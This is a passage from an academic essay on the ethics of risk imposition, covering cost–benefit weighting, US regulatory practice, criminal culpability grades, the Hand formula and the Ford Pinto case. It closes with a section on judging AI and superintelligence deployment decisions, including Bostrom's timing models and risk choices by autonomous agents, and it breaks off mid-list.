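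This reply is strongest if the neighbours receive the $100, or an equally good benefit from the factory. The factory then gives each of them a better prospect, and anyone who accepts the ex ante Pareto principle has a reason to allow it. If the money goes only to the owners and customers, the factory gives every neighbour a worse prospect. The official can still say that she did not know who would die, but she cannot say that the neighbours would have accepted the risk without compensation. Since an ordinary cost–benefit analysis does not require anyone to compensate the people put at risk, the reply does not justify every policy that passes.

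Broome's objection is also difficult to turn into a workable rule. If one death has an infinite cost, preventing one has an infinite benefit. A new road that will kill one builder and save a hundred drivers then has an infinite cost and an infinite benefit, and subtracting one from the other gives no answer. Any large building project is likely to cause at least one death, so a government that required full compensation for the dead would have to reject such projects. The objection undermines the claim that the test measures compensation, but officials still need a way to compare deaths with other costs.

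The gas leak involves a risk for which the usual method makes no sense, even to its supporters. At $10 million per expected death, releasing the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom then faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, costs $100 million. Sending in the repairman, whose risk is 0.9, costs $9 million. The neighbours' risk is at the upper end of what the EPA has in mind, but the repairman's is far outside it, and the $9 million is unrelated to any sum he would accept to take that risk.

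### Weights for people who are worse off

Cost–benefit analysts can respond to the complaint about distribution by giving a dollar more weight if it goes to a poorer person. In 2023, the White House Office of Management and Budget invited federal agencies to do this when it revised *Circular A-4*, its instructions for analysing regulations. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, explain that the revised version recommended an elasticity of 1.4, which means that the value of an extra dollar falls by about 1.4 per cent when a person's income rises by 1 per cent. Someone's weight is then

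(median income ÷ her income)<sup>1.4</sup>.

A person on half the median income has a weight of about 2.64, and a person on twice the median has a weight of about 0.38.

Suppose the factory's owners and customers have twice the median income and its neighbours have half the median. The neighbours can afford to pay only $50 each to avoid the risk, or $5 million in total.

| Method | Gain to owners and customers | Loss to neighbours | Net result |
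|---|---|---|---|
| What each group would pay | $12 million | $5 million | +$7 million |
| One average figure for every life | $12 million | $10 million | +$2 million |
| Income weights | $4.5 million | $13.2 million | −$8.7 million |

The weights reverse the result. An analyst who uses them must not also apply them to the average figure of $10 million, which already values the neighbours' safety at twice what they would pay. Weighting that figure would adjust for their poverty twice.

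In *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012), the legal scholar Matthew Adler proposes a more thorough change. He would replace the sum of money values with a *social welfare function*, a formula that ranks policies by the well-being of everyone they affect. The analyst first estimates each person's lifetime well-being, taking into account income, health and length of life, and then uses a prioritarian function to combine these levels. Adler prefers this function to a simple sum.

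This can change which lives a government saves. Suppose it can save either one 20-year-old or seven 70-year-olds, everyone it saves will live to 80, and each year of life is equally good. If every life has the same value, saving the seven is worth seven times as much. A utilitarian also saves the seven, because they gain 70 years in total and the young person gains 60. For a prioritarian who uses the square root, saving the young person is worth √80 − √20, or about 4.47, while saving the seven is worth 7 × (√80 − √70), or about 4.04. The prioritarian therefore saves the young person, because someone who dies at 20 has had a much worse life overall than someone who dies at 70.

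Many people would find that verdict unacceptable. The EPA does not adjust its figure for age, partly because the evidence is mixed, and it notes a concern that adjustments would support giving some people less protection than others. Analysts who use one figure for every life take a position on whether age should matter without explaining why, while Adler's method makes that moral choice explicit.

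When outcomes are uncertain, the method also requires a choice between ex ante and ex post assessment. Like any prioritarian view, it takes into account who benefits but not whether the neighbours agreed to the risk.

### American practice since 2025

The Office of Management and Budget's income weights were official advice only briefly. The revised circular applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, and agencies still had to present unweighted results. On 31 January 2025, *Executive Order 14192* (Trump, 2025) ordered the office to revoke the circular and restore the 2003 version, which it did in February. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also returned a companion circular to its 1992 version.

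Trump's order also required agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, and to keep the total additional cost of the year's regulations well below zero. That limit covers only costs, so an expensive rule counts against it no matter how many deaths the rule would prevent. In October 2025, a White House memorandum listed benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom", according to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025).

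In January 2026, the EPA stopped giving a money value to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It made the change in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on fossil-fuel turbines. The law firm Taft notes in *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines* that the formal analysis counted only compliance costs and savings. The agency said its earlier practices gave the public "a false sense of precision" (Hirji, *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*). It plans to estimate the emissions but not to value their effects until it has more confidence in its models.

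A spokeswoman for the EPA said the agency still considers health effects even though it does not put a dollar value on them. Critics doubt that it will give them much weight. The lawyer Richard Revesz told KIOS, in *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), that benefits are easier to ignore if only the costs are stated in dollars. Joseph Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under President Biden, said the EPA could express its uncertainty with a range of estimates, as it has before.

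Goffman's suggestion fits the evidence better. Estimates of the value of a statistical life differ by a factor of more than twenty, a good reason not to report a single precise total. But if the limit on fine particles prevents roughly 4,500 deaths, it passes the test at every value in that range, so an analyst can be very unsure of the value and still confident that the limit passes. Outside researchers still make such estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, puts the harm from additional air pollution after the repeal of standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

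The change applies only to these two pollutants. The EPA's general guidance on valuing the risk of death, last updated two weeks later, still recommends its standard figure, and the US Department of Transportation raised its own figure to $14.2 million in March 2026. The Department of Transportation can therefore count a road death as a loss of $14.2 million, while the EPA gives a death from soot no money value.

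The EPA's decision does not remove the need to compare lives with money, though people who think it wrong to price lives might welcome it. Someone must still decide whether to spend $0.6 billion to prevent 4,500 deaths. If she refuses because of the expense, she has treated preventing each death as worth less than $134,000, whether or not she writes the figure down.

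## Recklessness and negligence in the law

A criminal court usually has to ask what the defendant wanted or noticed, while an official who estimates how many deaths a policy will prevent does not have to ask this about anybody. If a driver kills a pedestrian, the court will treat her very differently depending on whether she meant to do it, knew it would happen, saw the danger and drove on, or never noticed it.

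### Four grades of culpability

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published its *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the Code recommends replacing words with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously", with four defined terms ranked from most to least culpable. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states whose culpability provisions the Code has influenced.

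Section 2.02 defines the four grades. A person who causes a death does so

- *purposely* if causing it is her conscious object;
- *knowingly* if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it;
- *recklessly* if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it;
- *negligently* if she is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it.

For recklessness and negligence, the defendant's conduct must also be a "gross deviation" from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do in her situation. If a criminal statute does not name a grade of culpability, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness.

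Suppose four drivers each drive through a barrier and into a street party at 60 miles an hour. The street and the crowd are the same each time, and anyone who looked at the evidence would put the chance of a death at 0.999.

| Grade | What the driver has in mind | Chance of a death on the evidence | Chance as the driver sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants to kill someone in the crowd | 0.999 | 0.999 |
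| Knowledge | Wants only to escape the police | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Recklessness | Thinks the crowd will probably scatter | 0.999 | 0.2 |
| Negligence | Is reading a message and has not seen the barrier | 0.999 | Has not considered it |

If somebody dies, the first two drivers are guilty of murder under the Code. The third is guilty of manslaughter, unless the jury finds that he showed extreme indifference to human life, which would make it murder. The fourth is guilty of negligent homicide, the least serious of the three crimes.

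A consequentialist cannot reproduce the law's grades by calculating expected value from either the evidence or each driver's own beliefs. On the evidence, all four acts have the same expected value. The drivers' beliefs separate some of the acts, since the third driver expects far fewer deaths than the second. But the first two drivers have the same beliefs and differ only in what they want, and the fourth driver's act looks harmless on his own beliefs, although the law punishes him for what he should have seen.

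Probability does matter to one of the grades, knowledge. A driver who correctly believes she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone cannot be acting knowingly, because a death is nowhere near certain. Purpose requires no minimum probability, so a poor shot who throws a brick at somebody in order to kill him acts purposely even if her chance of success is only 1 in 100. Someone who throws a brick into the street without looking is reckless if she thought of the people who might be there, and negligent if she should have thought of them but didn't.

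Recklessness also leaves some room for weighing risks against benefits, because the risk has to be unjustifiable. An ambulance driver can justify more danger to pedestrians than a joyrider can. A jury could use expected value to decide whether the risk was worth taking, and then ask what the driver knew. The Code makes it a crime to endanger someone's life recklessly even if nobody is hurt, so a court could convict the housemate who plays Russian roulette on a sleeper for imposing a pure risk.

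### Awareness in English law

In *R v Caldwell* (1981), Lord Diplock held that a person could be reckless if he gave no thought to an obvious risk. English courts convicted some people under this rule who had never noticed the risk, until the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, abandoned the rule in *R v G* (2003).

The case concerned two boys, aged 11 and 12. As the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* reports, they set fire to some newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread to the buildings and did about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realised it might spread. But the jury convicted them after the judge told it to ask whether the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable man, with no allowance for the boys' age.

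The Lords overturned the convictions. They held that failing to notice a risk may show stupidity or lack of imagination, but neither should expose someone to conviction for a serious crime. They thought it "neither moral nor just" to convict a person, least of all a child, because of what someone else would have foreseen. Under their test, a person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk.

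The Crown Prosecution Service's *Criminal Damage* gives this as the current test for damaging property. The one important exception is that someone too drunk to notice the danger generally cannot use that as a defence.

The English definition sets no minimum size of risk, unlike the American one. Australian federal law is closer to the American definition because it requires awareness of a "substantial risk", according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* on recklessness in common law countries. The English approach suits Nozick's question about how slight a probability of harm can violate a right, because a court doesn't need a fixed threshold if it can ask whether a particular risk was reasonable to take for a particular reason. Two juries may well answer that differently.

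Awareness can decide a case even when the defendant admits what he did. In *R v BCZ* (2025), a jury had convicted a father of child cruelty for pulling his four-year-old son's ear to discipline him. The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal because nobody at the trial had asked him whether he was aware of a risk of causing unnecessary suffering, and the judge had not told the jury to consider it. The lawyers also disagreed about whether a risk must be unreasonable when the recklessness concerns a circumstance or the manner of an act, rather than its result. The court left that question open. If the prosecution is right that the risk need not be unreasonable, someone who knowingly takes such a risk can be reckless however good her reasons are.

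### The Hand formula

The law of damages uses a less demanding kind of negligence, and in applying it judges have come close to using expected value. The best-known statement of this approach is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge.

In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored at a crowded pier in New York Harbor, carrying flour. Two men from a tug readjusted her ropes badly, and she drifted off with five other barges until a tanker's propeller broke a hole in her hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The attendant had left twenty-one hours earlier and gave the court a made-up reason for leaving. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly responsible for the sinking.

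Hand reasoned that an owner's duty to take precautions depends on three things, which he wrote as letters: the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose an unattended barge at a busy pier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sinking each day, the loss would be $100,000, and an attendant who could always prevent it costs $20 a day. The expected loss is $100 a day, so leaving the barge unattended is negligent. At a quiet pier, where the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $10 a day and the owner does not need to pay for an attendant.

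Most precautions only reduce a danger, so it is useful to compare a precaution's cost with the loss it prevents. If the attendant at the busy pier could save the barge half the time, hiring him would be worth $50 a day. If a second attendant raised the chance of saving it to 60 per cent, he would prevent only another $10 of loss a day at a cost of another $20, and the owner could reasonably do without him.

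Hand put no figures into his formula. He observed that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbour, but that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the attendant had an excuse for being absent. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

This is the same calculation as a cost–benefit analysis, and Hansson's objection about distribution applies to it. If a filter for a factory's fumes costs more than the value of the deaths it can be expected to prevent, the factory's owner is not negligent for omitting it. Under a pure negligence rule, the family of a neighbour killed by the fumes receives nothing. The formula also treats a danger to an owner's own barge like a danger to other people's. Hand formulated it for injuries to others, then applied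 it to the owner's own loss.

Scholars disagree about how much the formula explains. In *A Theory of Negligence* (1972), Richard Posner examined about 1,500 American appeal decisions from 1875 to 1905 and argued that they broadly encouraged people to take the precautions that were worth their cost. Richard Wright replied in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* (2003) that courts rarely use the formula and that it seldom explains their decisions. Hand conceded two years after the barge case that the quantities the formula needs are almost never available.

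Judges usually tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and don't mention a formula. Jurors can answer by comparing costs and risks, or by deciding that a careful person does not endanger strangers merely to save money. The American Law Institute's later summary of the law lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the main considerations. This supports a loose version of Hand's idea, but it doesn't show that juries multiply likelihood by severity.

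### The Ford Pinto

Ford, which began selling a small car called the Pinto in 1970, has become the standard example of a company that made this calculation and lost in court. In 1972, a nearly new Pinto stalled, and it burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her thirteen-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body.

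In 1978, a California jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The jury had heard about Ford's crash tests and inexpensive changes that would have made the fuel tank safer. The trial judge reduced the punitive award to $3.5 million, still the largest in American history at the time, according to EBSCO. An appeal court upheld it in 1981. The court accepted that a company could deserve punitive damages for consciously disregarding the probability that its conduct would injure people, which is close to recklessness.

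In the popular version of the story, which Gavin repeats in Belt Magazine, a secret memorandum revealed that Ford had priced burning to death in a Pinto at $200,000. The memorandum exists, but Ford's analysts wrote it in 1973 for the federal road safety regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. They estimated the effects for all the cars and light trucks that every manufacturer sold in the United States:

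| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 | $137.5 million |
| Deaths prevented | 180 × $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 × $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Vehicles saved | 2,100 × $700 | $1.5 million |

The benefits came to about $49.5 million, so the change failed the test. The $200,000 was based on the regulator's figures from 1972. The document was written after Ford had designed the Pinto and Grimshaw had been burned, so it cannot record a decision about the fuel tank in his car.

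The law professor Gary Schwartz set much of this out in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). He also found that claims of hundreds of deaths from Pinto fires were greatly exaggerated, and that the car was about as safe overall as other small cars, though its record in rear-end fires was worse. But he thought it plausible that Ford had rejected a safer design mainly because of the cost, knowing that more of its customers might die.

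The calculation's fault is the value it placed on a death, which applying Hand's formula does not by itself correct. A better value could have reversed the result with the same method. The change would have passed if the analysts had valued a death at more than about $690,000, or roughly $4.8 million in 2022 dollars, which is less than half the EPA's present figure. A survey in 1972 would have produced a lower figure than one now because people were poorer, but the regulator based its estimate mostly on lost earnings and not on what people would pay for safety.

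Ford was also tried for reckless homicide in Indiana, after three teenagers died in another Pinto that a van had hit from behind. As Epstein describes, there was so much publicity against Ford that the company got the trial moved to a small town fifty miles away. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. Prosecutors in a criminal trial have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, so this verdict is compatible with the one in California.

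### How jurors respond

If jurors dislike seeing a company weigh lives against money, a careful company might be safer not making the calculation. The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested this in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) with nearly 500 adults eligible for jury service. They read about a car company that left out a safety improvement, after which people burned to death. In some versions, the company had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save.

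The participants tended to punish the company more severely if it had made the comparison. They awarded larger punitive damages when it had used a higher value for each life. Viscusi thought the higher value had probably given them a higher starting point for their awards.

The first result may not be a mistake, because a written analysis is good evidence that the company knew people would die, and that awareness separates recklessness from negligence. The second result is much harder to defend. A company that values lives more highly shows more concern for its customers and will reject fewer safety measures, but it can expect a larger penalty for those it does reject. People judged these hypothetical cases alone, so real juries, which hear arguments and deliberate, might respond less strongly.

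*Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), by Francis Shen and colleagues, tested whether members of the public distinguish the Code's grades. Participants read short stories in which a man harmed someone, and the stories differed in what he wanted and what he was aware of. They rated how much punishment he deserved, and in some of the studies they also sorted his state of mind into the Code's categories. They reliably distinguished purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, even without the legal definitions, but they often failed to distinguish knowing from reckless conduct.

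That is the boundary between the second and third drivers at the street party, and it can be the difference between murder and manslaughter. The second driver expects a death and the third thinks one is unlikely, so people had the most trouble seeing a difference in probability. They had much less trouble with purpose, which expected value ignores. The result supports Hansson's view that intention matters to ordinary moral judgment, but it also gives legislators some reason to doubt that four grades are more useful than three.

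### Judging drivers and judging driving

The consequentialist can reply, as she did about the two bricks, that all four drivers did the same terrible thing and the legal question is then how much to blame each of them. Placani similarly holds that an act is wrong if the balance of reasons is against it, while the agent's culpability depends on her state of mind. The *Model Penal Code* fits this quite well, since its drafters call the four grades "kinds of culpability" and ask separately whether a risk was unjustifiable.

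Placani thinks, however, that intention bears on more than blame. Someone who acts in order to cause harm acts for a bad reason, and this counts against the act unless something else, such as self-defence, justifies it. She also suggests that intentions should matter more than expected consequences when we judge an unfinished act, because agents control what they intend but not what happens next. Utilitarians will not be persuaded, because they think reasons for and against an act come from its consequences. But they still have to explain why the state should punish the drivers differently.

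A consequentialist can justify punishing intent more severely than carelessness by the effects of punishment. Suppose that one driver is trying to run over an enemy and another is merely careless, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone today. If nobody dies, the careless driver will probably go home, but the other may try again tomorrow. After thirty attempts his chance of success is about 3 per cent, and he may also find a better method. Locking him up therefore prevents more deaths than locking up the careless driver. A threat also has to be more severe to deter someone who wants the death than someone who gains little from the risk. Punishing negligence can still do some good, because drivers who fear punishment may put their phones away before they set off.

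This explains much of the grading, but deterrence can justify penalties that most people would call unfair. If the police catch nearly every attempted murderer but very few careless drivers, a legislator who cares only about deterrence has a reason to punish those few drivers very severely. Convicting the two boys might have made other children, or their parents, more careful with fire, but the Lords did not ask whether it would. They acquitted the boys because they did not think the boys were culpable enough to deserve conviction.

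The distinction between agents and acts helps the consequentialist less with consent. In 1914, the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that, except in emergencies, a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits an assault, even if the operation is meant to help. If the patient agreed, the same operation is lawful. The court does not compare the operation's benefit with its risk, and it does not treat the missing consent as a sign of bad character. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, English law also gives a person a lawful excuse for damaging property if she honestly believed that the owner agreed. This excuse again depends on what the defendant believed, so only the surgeon's case is clearly about the act.

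### Recklessness as the basic fault

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that the law needs only one of the four grades. In their view, people are culpable when they choose to act in a way that shows too little concern for others. How culpable they are depends on the risks they believe they are imposing and on their reasons for doing so.

Recklessness already has this structure. An agent acts with knowledge when she thinks the harm is almost certain, which is usually worse because few reasons could justify so great a risk. Acting with purpose is usually worse because wanting someone to die is such a bad reason for endangering him. Alexander and Ferzan would also drop the requirement that the risk be substantial. Someone who exposes strangers to a one-in-a-million chance of death purely for the thrill would then count as reckless, because she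 has no good reason to impose even that risk.

They don't think negligence is culpable at all. In one of their examples, a father leaves his small child in the bath when guests arrive for a party. He gets distracted and forgets, and the child drowns. The danger never entered his mind while he was talking to his guests, so he did not choose to take the risk. He may be culpable for leaving the bathroom, if he realised then that he might forget. Similarly, the driver who never saw the barrier was reckless if she knew that picking up her phone was dangerous.

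Alexander and Ferzan also object to asking what a reasonable person would have noticed. If we imagine a reasonable person with exactly the father's thoughts at that moment, she has forgotten the child too. If we imagine one who knows all the facts, she knows whether the child will drown, and has no risk to estimate. If we replace only some of the father's beliefs, we have to decide which ones, and Alexander and Ferzan see no principled way to choose.

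H. L. A. Hart had already defended punishment for some kinds of negligence. He held that we can justly blame people who had the ability and a fair opportunity to take care, even if they gave the matter no thought. By this test, the father is to blame if he was capable of remembering, while an 11-year-old who could not have foreseen how a fire would spread may be blameless. Paying attention is partly a skill that people can exercise or neglect, so Hart's position seems more plausible than the claim that nobody is ever to blame for forgetting.

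English law follows neither view consistently. Under *R v G*, an adult who gives no thought to a fire is not reckless about the damage it does. Yet a doctor who kills a patient through gross negligence can be guilty of manslaughter without noticing the danger. Alexander and Ferzan would abolish that kind of conviction, but their argument applies to punishment and not to damages, so a court could still make a barge owner who never thought about the danger bear his share of the loss.

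## Judging the deployment of AI systems

A developer that releases an AI system can put almost everyone at risk with one decision, and few of those people will have had any say in it. The system may also protect them, for example by helping doctors find new treatments. The appraisals described so far can lead to different conclusions about whether to release it, even when nobody disputes the facts.

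### One release decision

All the figures in this example are invented. Without the release, each person has an 8 per cent chance of dying in the next decade, and people's deaths are independent of one another. If the developer releases the system, there is a 0.6 per cent chance that it kills everyone. Otherwise, new treatments lower each person's chance of dying to 7 per cent. After the release, each person's total chance of dying is

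0.006 + 0.994 × 0.07 = 0.0756.

Someone who minimises expected deaths favours the release, which saves about 35 million lives on average in a population of eight billion. Anyone who accepts the ex ante Pareto principle also favours it, because it gives every person a better prospect. Both kinds of prioritarian favour it too, if people are otherwise equally well off.

A planner who applies Buchak's formula to the total number of deaths may reject the release. Let utility be minus the share of the population that dies, and let *r*(*p*) = *p*². Without the release, almost exactly 8 per cent will die, which scores −0.08. The release scores

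−1 + 0.994² × 0.93 = −0.0811.

Yet someone with the same risk function who thought only about his own survival would choose the release.

| Measure | No release | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of the population that dies | 8% | 7.56% |
| Each person's chance of dying | 8% | 7.56% |
| Chance that everyone dies | almost zero | 0.6% |
| Risk-weighted score for total deaths | −0.0800 | −0.0811 |
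| Risk-weighted score for one person's survival | −0.154 | −0.145 |

The last two rows differ because the release makes deaths more likely to happen together, which affects the total but not any one person's chances. The release lowers expected deaths as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 1.08 per cent. Risk weighting halves that limit to about 0.54 per cent.

The verdict also depends on the assumption that deaths without the release are independent. Suppose the 8 per cent includes a 0.3 per cent chance that some other disaster, such as an engineered plague, kills everyone, and that the release would prevent this disaster. Not releasing the system then scores −0.0828, so risk weighting also favours the release.

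The example leaves out future people, and anyone who counts them can reject the release without being averse to risk. Releasing the system has a lower expected value than not releasing it if extinction is more than about 1.74 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Longtermists would usually put the ratio far higher, although Pettigrew's argument about miserable futures complicates their case.

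It also gives everybody the same prospect, which no real release would do. Suppose instead that the treatments cut each person's risk by an eighth. An 80-year-old with a 50 per cent chance of dying would then have a 44 per cent chance, but a 20-year-old's chance would rise from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. The release would worsen the prospects of anyone whose risk was below about 4.6 per cent, so the ex ante Pareto principle no longer supports it.

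Even if everyone gains, Hansson's rule of fair exchange also raises the question of whether the gains are shared fairly. If the developer's owners become enormously rich while other people live slightly longer, the release works to everyone's advantage without giving everyone a fair share. And if the treatments reach only people who can afford them, everyone else bears the chance of catastrophe and gets no benefit in return.

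### Superintelligence as surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom thinks building such a system is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have made. His reason is that everyone alive will die eventually, and about 170,000 people die every day.

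His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

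(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. This startling limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success would add only 20 years, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the limit at 33.3 per cent.

Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should launch a system with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, because waiting may make it safer. In his next model, people die at a yearly rate *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls at a rate *s* as safety research progresses. If the launch happens after *t* years, the expected number of remaining years is

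*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>) / *m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> × (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*st*</sup>) / *m*<sub>1</sub>.

The part before the plus sign counts the years people live before the launch. The rest is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months for an initial risk of 20 per cent and 9.4 years for an initial risk of 50 per cent. If people also discount future years by 3 per cent a year, these delays lengthen to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

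In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. It is then often best to finish the system quickly and wait some months or a few years before deploying it. If researchers can also test the system, the developer should base the deployment decision on the results rather than fix a date in advance.

Bostrom allows for risk aversion by making each extra year of life count for slightly less than the one before, which lengthens the delays moderately. But this adjustment applies to the length of each person's life, so on his model a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is exactly as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Bostrom even suggests reading the probability of doom as the expected fraction of people who die. A planner who applied *r*(*p*) = *p*² to the total years lived would lower the highest acceptable probability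 of doom in his simplest model from 97 to 83 per cent. Her aversion to catastrophe matters most when the benefits are modest. If success would add only 20 years, she would lower the limit from 33 to 18 per cent.

He also considers who gains. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to people who are worse off favours an earlier launch. Younger and healthier people have reason to want a later one.

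Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for faster development abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* complains that the life-years calculation assumes away almost all the moral problems, and expects people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway. The reply is that the interests of existing people are one part of a plausible moral view and worth studying separately. Bostrom sets future generations aside and says that his models do not support any policy by themselves.

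The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A surgeon who operated on everyone in a city without asking would be assaulting every patient, even if life expectancy there would rise on average.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks a related question about wealth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom describes the model, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

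A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Running it a little longer makes people richer in every later year but puts all those years at risk. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth more than

0.10 ÷ 0.01 = 10

times what people consume in a year.

Suppose a year of life is now worth six years' consumption. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, a year of life becomes worth ten years' consumption after 40 years, by which time the AI has had about a one in three chance of killing everyone. If utility levels off faster, with the part that depends on consumption *c* equal to −1/*c*, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. She maximises expected utility in both cases, and only the value she places on extra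 wealth differs.

Jones also found that the planner will tolerate much more risk if AI lowers ordinary death rates. The planner's choice is then more like Bostrom's, because the possible gains include extra years of life as well as consumption. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. This is worrying if the people who control a release care mostly about themselves.

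### Asking the public

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The first condition concerns the prospect a launch would offer, and the second concerns the public's permission, which a developer can't establish by showing that life expectancy would rise.

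The statement does not require everyone to agree, so a release that met its conditions could still expose some people to risk without their consent. If 70 per cent of the world's population approved, about 2.4 billion people would not. Many of them would live in countries whose governments have no authority over the developer.

Bostrom could answer that a ban also exposes people to death without asking them, since some would have lived if superintelligence had cured their disease. This answer has force for a consequentialist, who compares what happens under each policy. Someone who believes people have a right not to have risks imposed on them will usually distinguish endangering a person from failing to rescue him, as we distinguish a driver who runs someone over from a scientist who retires before finding a cure.

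### Whose caution should a machine have?

After its release, an AI system may itself have to make risky choices. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether it should make them on behalf of its user or on behalf of the designers and regulators responsible for all such systems. She calls this the *moral proxy problem*. Her examples include self-driving cars, trading programs and robots that work as nurses or teachers.

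Suppose a company sells a rescue robot to a thousand coastguard stations. In an emergency, the robot can either save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving three people or none. An operator with *r*(*p*) = *p*² who thinks only about her own emergency prefers the certain rescue, like the donor who faced the same odds of curing blindness. She therefore wants a cautious robot that saves the one person.

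The designer expects each robot to face one such emergency. If they all play safe, they will save 1,000 people. If they all gamble and their results are independent, they will save 1,500 on average, and almost certainly more than 1,400. The designer gives gambling a score of about 1,473. The operator and designer would therefore program the robot differently, even though they agree about the value of a life and use the same risk function.

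In a seminar at the Global Priorities Institute, Thoma connected this with a familiar inconsistency between people's attitudes to risk when the stakes are small and their attitudes when the stakes are large. The combination violates expected utility theory, but the theory does not determine which attitude should change. A regulator therefore cannot use it to settle how cautious a robot should be.

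Designers may have another reason to consider all the cases together. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) explains that the safest driving style for one car depends on how the others behave, but a regulator can ask which style would be safest if every self-driving car used it. Thoma argues that it matters whether we consider the cars individually or together even if they do not affect one another.

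From the designer's perspective, bolder robots are better only if their failures are independent. If the same software fault could make every robot fail on the same day, gambling with all of them would be a single large bet, and a risk-averse designer should be more cautious than the operator would expect. Buchak would have the robot use the risk attitude of the swimmer who needs to be rescued, rather than the designer's or the operator's, if anyone knew it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude.

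### A cost function for a self-driving car

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that chooses a car's path by how it distributes risk among everyone nearby. For each possible path, the software calculates each person's risk as an expected value, multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do to that person, which is scored from 0 to 1. The harm score depends on the road users' speeds and masses and on the angle and place of impact, but not on anyone's age or sex.

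The cost of a path's risks is

*J*<sub>risk</sub> = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>R</sub>,

where each *w* is an adjustable weight and

- *J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk to all road users;
- *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users;
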